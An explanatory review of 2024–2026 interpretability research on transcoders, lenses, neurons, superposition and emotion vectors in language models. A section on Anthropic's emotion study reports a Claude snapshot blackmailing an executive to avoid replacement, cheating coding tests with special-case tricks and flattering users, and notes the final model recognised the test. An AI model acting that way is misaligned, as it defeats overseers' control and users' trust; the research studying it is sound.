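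### How far the result extends

The account covers one narrow behaviour in a model from 2024 and is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width. They also didn't study how it handles uncertainty about the count, or several possible next words of different lengths. They chose line breaking partly because the model does it well and they could generate labelled examples automatically. Few behaviours of interest have quantities as easy to label as a character count. The researchers also say their geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time.

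The representation, at least, appears in other models too. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated the probing on open models, with text wrapped at 150 characters, and found similar curves in models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families, usually with most of the variance in three dimensions. The layer where probes did best ranged from 3 to 18 depending on the model, later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

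GPT-2 XL predicted 19.7 per cent of newlines correctly, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent. T-Tech suggests that training data matter more than model size. Its analysis is correlational, so it doesn't establish that these models use the curve or that their attention heads rotate it.

### Transcoders that take a different route

Circuit tracing has a more basic weakness. A transcoder learns to match an MLP's outputs, and it may do so by a different method from the MLP's. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, gives a small example. The network to be explained computes the absolute value of each of its inputs, using two units per input:

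|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same method. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training data a single input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature for that input, which produced all three outputs at once. The original network has no such feature. The original method needs three active features for this input and the shortcut needs one, so a penalty on active features favours the shortcut.

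If the first entry of the input drops from 1 to 0.9, the original network lowers only its first output, while the memorising feature lowers all three. Olah therefore tried adding a penalty for responding differently from the original network to small input changes. The penalty removed the memorising feature in this example, but Olah presents it as a promising direction, not a finished solution.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps. For example, a network might first compute whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, then check in a later layer that both are true. A cross-layer transcoder could have one early feature for each of the four inputs that make the answer true, and these features could write the final answer directly into the later layer. Every output would be correct, but the graph would show one step where the network takes two. Changing the network's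 intermediate results would change its answer, but the graph would not show this dependence.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this failure in a small logical network whose true circuit is known, and argues that common sparsity penalties encourage it. For example, the penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use grows with the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a concatenated length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one such vector have lengths that add up to 4. Once an early feature is active, having it write later results as well therefore increases the penalty less than activating separate features for them.

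The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. The same paper reports that cross-layer transcoders and ordinary single-layer ones sometimes produce sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Without knowing the true circuit, a researcher can't tell from the disagreement which account is wrong.

Anthropic's researchers had acknowledged the risk before this criticism appeared. On a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then gives Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found that single-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers, while the cross-layer version did not show this. They accepted the risk because cross-layer graphs are much shorter and easier to read, and they treat a graph as a source of hypotheses to test in the original model. That defence is reasonable for claims that someone has tested, but it doesn't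 cover the untested parts of a graph. Even a test could miss a skipped step if it changes only the start of a chain and measures only the end.

This criticism applies less to the line-breaking account. It used a crosscoder instead of a cross-layer transcoder, and the evidence for its central claims comes from the weights of the model's own attention heads and from interventions in the model itself.

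Another response is to do without a learned substitute. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. For subject-verb agreement, they ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms, then set all but the top neurons to their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the difference, and removing those 200 instead eliminated nearly all of it.

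Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse than sparse autoencoder features, partly because they used the MLP's output, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Measuring the neurons before that mixing gave circuits about a hundred times smaller. Using the model's own neurons also avoids reconstruction errors and invented features. But Arora and colleagues also freeze attention patterns when they rank neurons, so their circuits don't explain why heads attend where they do either.

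## Describing features and neurons by their downstream effects

Researchers tracing a circuit have to work out what each feature or neuron in it represents. They usually label it from the passages that activate it most. Many also use the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. This scores every token as if the direction reached the output without passing through any more layers. Two features can have similar top passages and token scores but still affect the model differently, because later layers respond to them differently.

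### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe such a pair in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results from Anthropic. They asked a language model what colour grass is and looked at which cross-layer transcoder features were active. Two of them, A and B, seemed to represent green. Both were in the middle layers and active on the same token. The passages that activated them most strongly were mostly code that mentioned the colour, and the logit lens gave green-related tokens for both. Suppressing B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing A changed nothing.

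The later features that A and B feed into explain the difference. A connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, strings such as 6dbe5b that specify colours in web pages. B connects to features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". If A helps produce colour codes, suppressing it should matter when the model writes one. Asked for the hex value of green, the model normally answers 00FF00, but with A suppressed it answered 0000FF, which is blue. So A does have a causal role, which the question about grass couldn't reveal.

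Goel and colleagues list a feature's connections using a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). It starts from the direct weight between two features, the same kind used in attribution graphs. That weight can be large even if the two features are never active on the same text, and then it has no effect in practice. TWERA therefore adjusts each weight by how much the two features are active together. For example, a weight of 2 between features that are never active together would rank below a weight of 0.5 between features that often are.

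They then tested whether this information helps to predict a feature's effects. They collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing only one of the features changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and the researchers converted the rank of the right one into a score:

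normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Mean normalised rank |
| --- | --- |
| Top activating passages | 0.457 |
| Passages and logit lens tokens | 0.446 |
| Passages and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using the activating passages alone was little better than guessing. Downstream features helped more than logit lens tokens, but a score of 0.355 still means the right feature ranked between second and third out of five on average. The sample of ten groups is also small.

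One group came from a question about the colour of a sapphire. Three features looked related to blue, but only one of them changed the answer when suppressed, from "blue" to "red". Another connected to features for encoding colours as amounts of red, green and blue. This connection made the passages that activated it easier to understand, because they were about those three colours as a group. Goel and colleagues interpret the third as a general colour feature.

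They also compared several features related to desperation in a safety test. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. It was also the only one that changed the model's behaviour when strengthened.

A description based on connections still depends on the labels of the downstream features, which may have the same fault if they come only from activating passages. Following the connections to the logits avoids relying on those labels, but the effect then passes through more layers.

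### Input features and output features

Some features mainly reflect the text a model has just processed, while others mainly influence the text it generates next. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) call these input features and output features, and measure both roles for SAE features in two sizes of Gemma 2.

Both measurements start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for a feature. For the input score, Arad and colleagues take up to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly and find the token in each where it is most active. The score is the share of those tokens that are on the list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and greatly increase the feature's activation. They then calculate how much this promotes the listed token that the model ranks highest:

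output score = *P*(after) − *P*(before)

*P* = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

A feature for the word "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost 0. Moderate steering with it had no recognisable effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

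Among 100 randomly chosen features per layer, those in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores but near-zero output scores. The last third showed the opposite pattern. Features in between scored low on both, so we learn little about them from either score. They may act mainly through other features, as the two "green" features in the middle layers did.

Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, the model's short continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from a feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding features at random made no significant difference. Some improvement was likely, since the output score and the token count use the same list. The AxBench steering benchmark is a more independent test.

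| Method on AxBench, higher is better | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE features, as the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' run without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting instead of steering | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe their improvement as two- to threefold. The gain over their own run without selection was 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31, so part of the larger figure comes from other differences between the two studies. Prompting outperformed all the SAE methods.

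### The same feature in different contexts

An output score from one neutral prompt can't show whether a feature has the same effect elsewhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to find out. They remove one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active and compare the resulting changes in the logits. For feature *j* in context *c*, the change is

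Δⱼ(*c*) = logits(*h̄* − *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ) − logits(*h̄*)

Here *h̄* is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation in that context, *z*ⱼ is the feature's activation and *d*ⱼ is its direction. Both terms use the reconstruction, because comparing with the original activation would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's errors. Removing the feature always changes *h̄* along *d*ⱼ, so if the logits change in different directions in different contexts, the later layers cause the difference.

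Hoang and colleagues expected the similarity of a feature's effects across prompts to depend on the feature's role. A value-like feature carries specific information. For example, a feature for Paris might have similar effects whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying a word that appeared earlier.

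The cosine similarity between a feature's effects on the logits, averaged over all pairs of contexts, measures how close the feature comes to having one constant effect. Suppose removing a copying feature lowers only the logit of the word to be copied. If we write the changes in the "apple" and "car" logits as a vector, the effect is (−1, 0) when the word is "apple" and (0, −1) when it is "car". The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0, although the feature does the same job both times.

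The researchers tested three SAE designs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. To find pointer-like features, they used tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence of random words or applying an invented rule like "Every storpist is a stopin". They kept features that were active in at least 90 per cent of the examples that the model answered correctly. Performance on the tasks depended on these features. On one task with arbitrary labels, removing nine of them cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing equally large sets of similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

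The value-like features came from a task about cities and countries. An automatic search selected features that together could change the country the model gave for a city. Combining the three SAE designs, and leaving out features with too few usable contexts, gives these totals:

| Effect on the logits | Pointer-like features | Value-like features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One constant direction | 3 | 25 |
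| Variation mostly within a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Other simple patterns | 0 | 26 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| No category fitted | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Only about 1 per cent of the pointer-like features and 0.2 per cent of the value-like ones pushed the logits in one constant direction. The value-like features had structured effects more often than the pointer-like ones, but these effects usually involved several directions. Removing a feature for France might raise the logits of other countries in one prompt and shift the model towards another language in a different prompt.

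The totals make the comparison look cleaner than it is. Hoang and colleagues selected pointer-like features partly because they were active whatever the correct answer was, and such features are less likely to have a constant effect on particular words. More than half of the features in each group fitted no category. The results also cover only one layer of one model, layer 12, which is halfway through the network. Arad and colleagues found most of their output features in the last third, where fewer layers remain to alter a feature's effect.

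### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works poorly in early layers because it ignores how later layers transform the residual stream. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), adds an estimate of that transformation. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the change in one number in the final residual stream per tiny change in one number at an earlier layer. For layer *ℓ*, the researchers compute

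*J* = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*, *t*)

where *t* is the token position of the change and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. They average over positions and 1,000 ordinary texts. To read an activation *h*, they multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's usual final steps:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

*W* is the matrix that produces logits, "norm" is the model's final rescaling, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Replacing *J* with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

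For example, suppose the residual stream has two numbers, and the last step uses the first to score "cat" and the second to score "dog". If the later layers always swap the two numbers, an activation *h* = (1, 0) in a middle layer leads the model to output "dog", but the logit lens gives "cat". The Jacobian *J* for this swap has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so *Jh* is (0, 1), and the Jacobian lens correctly gives "dog".

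Averaging picks out words that an activation tends to promote across many contexts. Suppose one direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 in all 1,000 texts, while another raises the logit of a different word in each text by 1. The first direction's average effect on "spider" is 0.5, but the second's average effect on each word is only 0.001. The lens should therefore work better for value-like features than for pointer-like ones, whose effects depend on the prompt.

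*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. The Jacobian lens therefore reveals the unstated intermediate step, "spider", several layers earlier than the logit lens.

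Each reading is still an average prediction, and later layers may respond differently to a particular prompt. *J-Space* notes that researchers have to intervene to show that the model uses the word they read, as Anthropic's researchers did in their experiments on reasoning. The lens also gives only single tokens, so it handles concepts with multi-token names poorly. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of a model.

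Some of the noise comes from token positions with unreliable gradients. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revised version, the J++ lens, that groups similar activations and computes a separate Jacobian for each group. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens.

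### Why researchers moved away from neurons

In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This would explain polysemanticity, in which a single neuron responds to unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates superposition with two neurons that represent five concepts.

Let the five concepts, P to T, be directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, with P along the first neuron's axis. The dot product of the activation with a concept's direction gives the reading for that concept.

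| Concept | Reading when only P is present | Reading when P and R are present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Q | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| R | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| S | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| T | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Ignoring readings below 0.5 gives the right answer when only P is present, but falsely detects Q when P and R are both present. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts occur together. In a space with thousands of dimensions, many more directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so each pair interferes much less.

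The first neuron's activation is 1.00 for P, 0.31 for Q and T, and −0.81 for R and S. No single concept describes this neuron, although each concept has its own clear direction. Anthropic's interpretability site, Transformer Circuits Thread, presents the company's 2022 work "Toy Models of Superposition" as a way to study how neurons come to mix unrelated concepts. Anthropic's "Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components" (2023) called uninterpretable neurons "a serious roadblock" and proposed breaking groups of neurons into features instead. Sparse autoencoders became the standard tool for doing so.

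### What individual neurons write

In 2026, several groups reconsidered neurons as units of analysis. In January, Arora and colleagues reported that circuits made of MLP neurons were as sparse as those made of SAE features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) then looked at what each neuron contributes to the output.

In many current models, each neuron has a fixed output vector that it can either add or subtract. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". The input determines when and how strongly the neuron adds the vector, and the Jacobian lens estimates which words the vector promotes.

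One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes the output "John" in both cases. The two subjects seem otherwise unrelated, and an automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This answers the objection that each layer might use its own code, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare.

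A third objection was that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still tell how the model recalled it.

These results don't conflict with those of Hoang and colleagues. An SAE feature also has a fixed direction, but removing the feature can change the logits differently in different prompts. The Jacobian lens likewise gives the meaning of a neuron's output vector as an average over contexts, and a neuron that supports an operation such as copying might not have a stable meaning.

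Shone and Dunlap chose neurons for practical tasks using the passages that activated them, automated descriptions and Jacobian lens readings, without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

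### Neurons as units of computation

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that chooses a few groups for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, so most of those neurons' influence comes from their strongest activations.

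They then traced the circuits around each neuron to find which earlier neurons activate it and how later ones use its output. They grouped these circuits into modes, each a distinct function of the neuron. Most neurons had only one mode or one that was far more important than the rest, and the others had only a few important modes. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

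Automated research agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested them in three ways. A model given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is fairly easy, since random text is rarely about the same subject. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

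### Whether superposition was the wrong explanation

In the informal Goodfire essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. One famous example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. A car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons, and they interpreted this as the network storing the feature for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

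Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to poor architecture and weak tools. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions whose sizes varied by a factor of 300. In smaller versions, neurons represented broader categories rather than mixtures of unrelated things. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for different kinds of car.

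Cammarata calls another source of apparent mixing "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final inputs might think they were unrelated, although each step naturally extends the one before.

Neurons in language models also look more interpretable than they did in 2023, when human raters gave the median neuron in a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be positive or negative has two. Cammarata describes the audits behind these estimates as preliminary and notes that the figures depend on how much one counts weak activations.

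They also depend on what counts as one function. The "John" neuron has one function if we describe it by the word it promotes, and two if we describe it by the people and things that the word refers to. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prefer to classify neurons by their computational functions, treating similarity among the texts that activate them as a secondary question.

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting something like superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The stream has much more need for compression, which fits Elhage and colleagues' calculation that a deep model has many times more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Linsefors argues that superposition in the neurons as well would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would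 probably not be worthwhile. On this view, researchers could often interpret neurons directly but would still need to separate the features in the stream that connects them.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, challenges how far Goodfire's sparsity result extends. The researchers behind this account asked how many neurons a model must keep active on each token if its prediction error may rise by no more than 2.9 per cent. They tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token, because the larger model has so many more. The number also rose in the three other families of models without experts, by between 1.4 and 6.1 times.

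Goodfire's figure leaves out a shared expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent.

Having so many active neurons makes a complete account of a prediction harder to write, even if every neuron has a clear label. But these counts don't refute Cammarata's estimate, because individual neurons could still be easy to interpret. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90 per cent estimate separately by labelling neurons.

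## Changing representations to test behaviour in large language models

A label for a neuron or feature implies a prediction about what changing that neuron or feature will do. Most tests so far have looked for the effect in the next word or a short answer. In 2026 Anthropic published two much larger studies, in which researchers changed representations inside Claude models and observed the effects on the models' preferences, reports, reasoning and actions, sometimes over long tasks. The researchers take no position on whether a model is conscious or feels anything, and their evidence concerns only function.

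### Finding vectors for emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "desperate" and "blissful". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. A character in each story feels the emotion, but the text never names it. The researchers averaged the model's residual stream over each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then calculated

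emotion vector = average over that emotion's stories − average over all emotions

Some of the remaining differences were unrelated to emotion. To reduce these, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions that accounted for half the variance in those activations, and removed those directions from every vector.

The vectors respond to more than emotional wording. In one prompt, a user says that they feel great after taking some Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams makes the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although the user sounds equally cheerful in both versions. The early layers show no clear difference.

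The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the words that come next. In eight test conversations, their values during the model's reply correlated more strongly with their values just before the reply (0.87) than with those at the end of the user's message (0.59).

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that a speaker might have while discussing something else. They trained a probe on dialogues in which the speaker hid an emotion or talked about an unrelated subject. Its accuracy in identifying the correct emotion from 15 options ranged from 39 to 83 per cent, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 per cent by chance. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data, and didn't treat its accuracy as evidence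 of a lasting state.

### Preferences between activities

To measure the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose one activity from every pair in a list of 64, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the 4,032 choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

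Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to have lower ones (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model by adding a vector at the words describing half of the activities, leaving the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win 77 per cent of the time after the first shift and 15 per cent after the second.

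They repeated this with 35 vectors and found a correlation of 0.85 between how well a vector had predicted preferences and how much steering with it changed them. This is much stronger evidence than two well-chosen examples, because the 35 include vectors that should raise preferences, lower them or do little.

### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

In the blackmail test, the model plays a company's email assistant. It reads that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test and did not attempt blackmail.

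In the cheating test, the model has to write code that passes a set of tests that no legitimate solution can pass. It can admit that it has failed, or find a trick that passes the tests without doing what they are meant to check. In one task, it has to add up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The numbers in each test list happen to be evenly spaced, so the model can pass with a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists.

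The table gives the rates for one blackmail scenario and for the list task. A steering strength of 0.05 means adding a vector 5 per cent as long as a typical activation at that layer, and −0.05 means subtracting it.

| Steering | Blackmail (%) | Cheating on the list task (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22 | 30 |
| "Desperate", +0.05 | 72 | 100 |
| "Desperate", −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| "Calm", +0.05 | 0 | 0 |
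| "Calm", −0.05 | 66 | 100 |

Across seven coding tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 per cent as the researchers increased the strength of the "desperate" representation from −0.1 to +0.1. Increasing "calm" over the same range reduced the rate from about 65 to about 10 per cent. When the researchers added "desperate" in the list task, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its writing, so reading the transcript would not have revealed the cause.

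Adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to go along with implausible claims, such as a user's belief that their paintings predict disasters. Subtracting these vectors made it harsher.

### From "can drive" to "normally drives"

The steering results establish that these vectors can cause the behaviour. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation, since the effects depend on which vector the researchers add. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a negative mood isn't enough to cause it. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, above which the rate fell. At high strengths, the model sometimes revealed the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer threaten to expose it.

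Whether the same vectors normally drive the behaviour depends on how much they vary when nobody is steering. If the effect is roughly linear,

normal contribution ≈ effect per unit × natural variation

Suppose adding 0.5 to a vector raises a score by 50, but the vector varies by only 0.01 between ordinary prompts. The vector then accounts for a difference of only about 1 point between those prompts, even though steering with it has a large effect.

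The published readings suggest that steering in the preference experiment went far beyond the natural range of activation. Readings for the "blissful" vector ranged from −0.019 to 0.038 across activities. If these are cosine similarities, as several of the study's other readings are, the steering strength of 0.5 was nearly nine times the width of that range. The blackmail test used a strength of 0.05, which is much closer to the natural range, so its results are more relevant to ordinary behaviour.

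Strong steering can create activations that no input would produce, and it can also change how the model represents the options it is choosing between. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while they added a "blissful" vector. At a strength of 0.3, the model called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used for the preference scores, it wrote about spreading happiness and didn't mention fraud. Part of the shift in preferences may therefore occur because the model no longer represents the activity accurately.

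The effect of steering also depended on the layer. Readings from the "blissful" and "hostile" vectors predicted preferences about equally well at every depth, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers and little effect elsewhere.

The researchers also ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 50 times each without steering. The versions that produced more blackmail also activated the "desperate" vector more, even before the model began its reply. However, a more threatening prompt might increase both desperation and blackmail without one causing the other. Subtracting the "desperate" vector made the blackmail disappear, which is stronger evidence that desperation contributes to it. But subtracting a fixed amount may push the vector's activation below its normal range, and so add something like calm instead of just removing desperation.

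A closer test would record the vector's value on a version of the scenario without the threat, write that value into the threatening version, and measure how much less often the model blackmails. Sofroniew and colleagues expect behaviour like blackmail to involve many interacting representations and circuits, not only emotion vectors. It seems reasonable to conclude that the "desperate" vector contributes to blackmail in unsteered runs, but these experiments don't show how much.

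### The workspace hypothesis

The second study, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), concerns a much more general function. It introduces this function by pointing out that a reader's brain adjusts posture and breathing without the reader noticing, while the reader can describe and reason with a mental image or a deliberate plan. Global workspace theory explains this difference with a shared store of limited size, whose contents are available to many specialised processes that otherwise run separately.

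*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that something like a global workspace has developed in Claude. Its candidate representations are the directions used by the Jacobian lens, one for each token in the vocabulary. The researchers define the J-space as everything that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

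Their main intervention swaps two concepts. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and the activation *h* contains amounts *c*₁ and *c*₂ of them, the new activation is

*h*′ = *h* + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)(*v*₂ − *v*₁)

If a representation contains 0.8 of the "spider" direction and 0.1 of the "ant" direction, the swap subtracts 0.7 of "spider" and adds 0.7 of "ant", leaving 0.1 of "spider" and 0.8 of "ant". The part of the representation orthogonal to both directions stays the same.

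### Report and deliberate control

In the test of verbal report, the model has to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens also showed "Soccer". After the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose these directions for their effect on what the model says. They also tested whether other representations of the same concept would work as well. For each concept, they derived a vector without using the lens, from the model's activations when someone asks about that concept. They split each vector into the part inside the J-space, which had only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials,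 compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

The comparison scales both parts to the same size, but in the model itself the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The result therefore again measures what a representation can do at a chosen strength. When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the J-space at its normal values, the effect fell to zero, so what little influence the remainder had on the report passed through the J-space.

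The experiments on deliberate control change the model's instructions rather than its activations. The model copied a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, and the lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". When the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Without such instructions, the target concepts almost never appeared.

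The model's control is far from complete. When the model was told to ignore something, that thing appeared less often than when the model was told to think about it, but more often than when the task wasn't mentioned. In another test with 40 concepts, the model was told not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, but the concept still reached the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial.

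### Steps in reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. In Claude too, the lens showed the unstated step, "spider", in the middle layers. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

Across 50 prompts with one unstated step, swapping that step produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the step took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has the answer. If swapping the step worked simply because the "spider" direction contains some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

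The researchers repeated the split between the J-space and the remainder, this time for the unstated steps in 90 prompts. The table shows the results beside those for verbal report. The two columns use different measures of success, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| What the researchers swapped | Report: new item in top five (%) | Reasoning: new answer ranked first (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
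| The lens directions themselves | 88 | 60 |
| The part of the concept's vector inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| The remainder | 5 | 28 |
| The remainder, with the J-space held at normal values | 0 | 6 |

The 28 per cent is too large to ignore. Most of it disappears when the J-space can't change, so the remainder seems to act mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. The 6 per cent that persists may be produced in some other way.

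### One swap, several questions

If many processes can read the same representation, a single swap should redirect all of them. One experiment used prompts about the capital of France, the language most people there speak, and its continent. Replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China" in the same way for each prompt made the model give China's capital, language and continent.

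This test is demanding because a direction that only promoted one particular answer would fail on the other questions. Across four kinds of concept (countries, months, animals and numbers), with four questions about each, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 40 per cent. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101, or 53 per cent.

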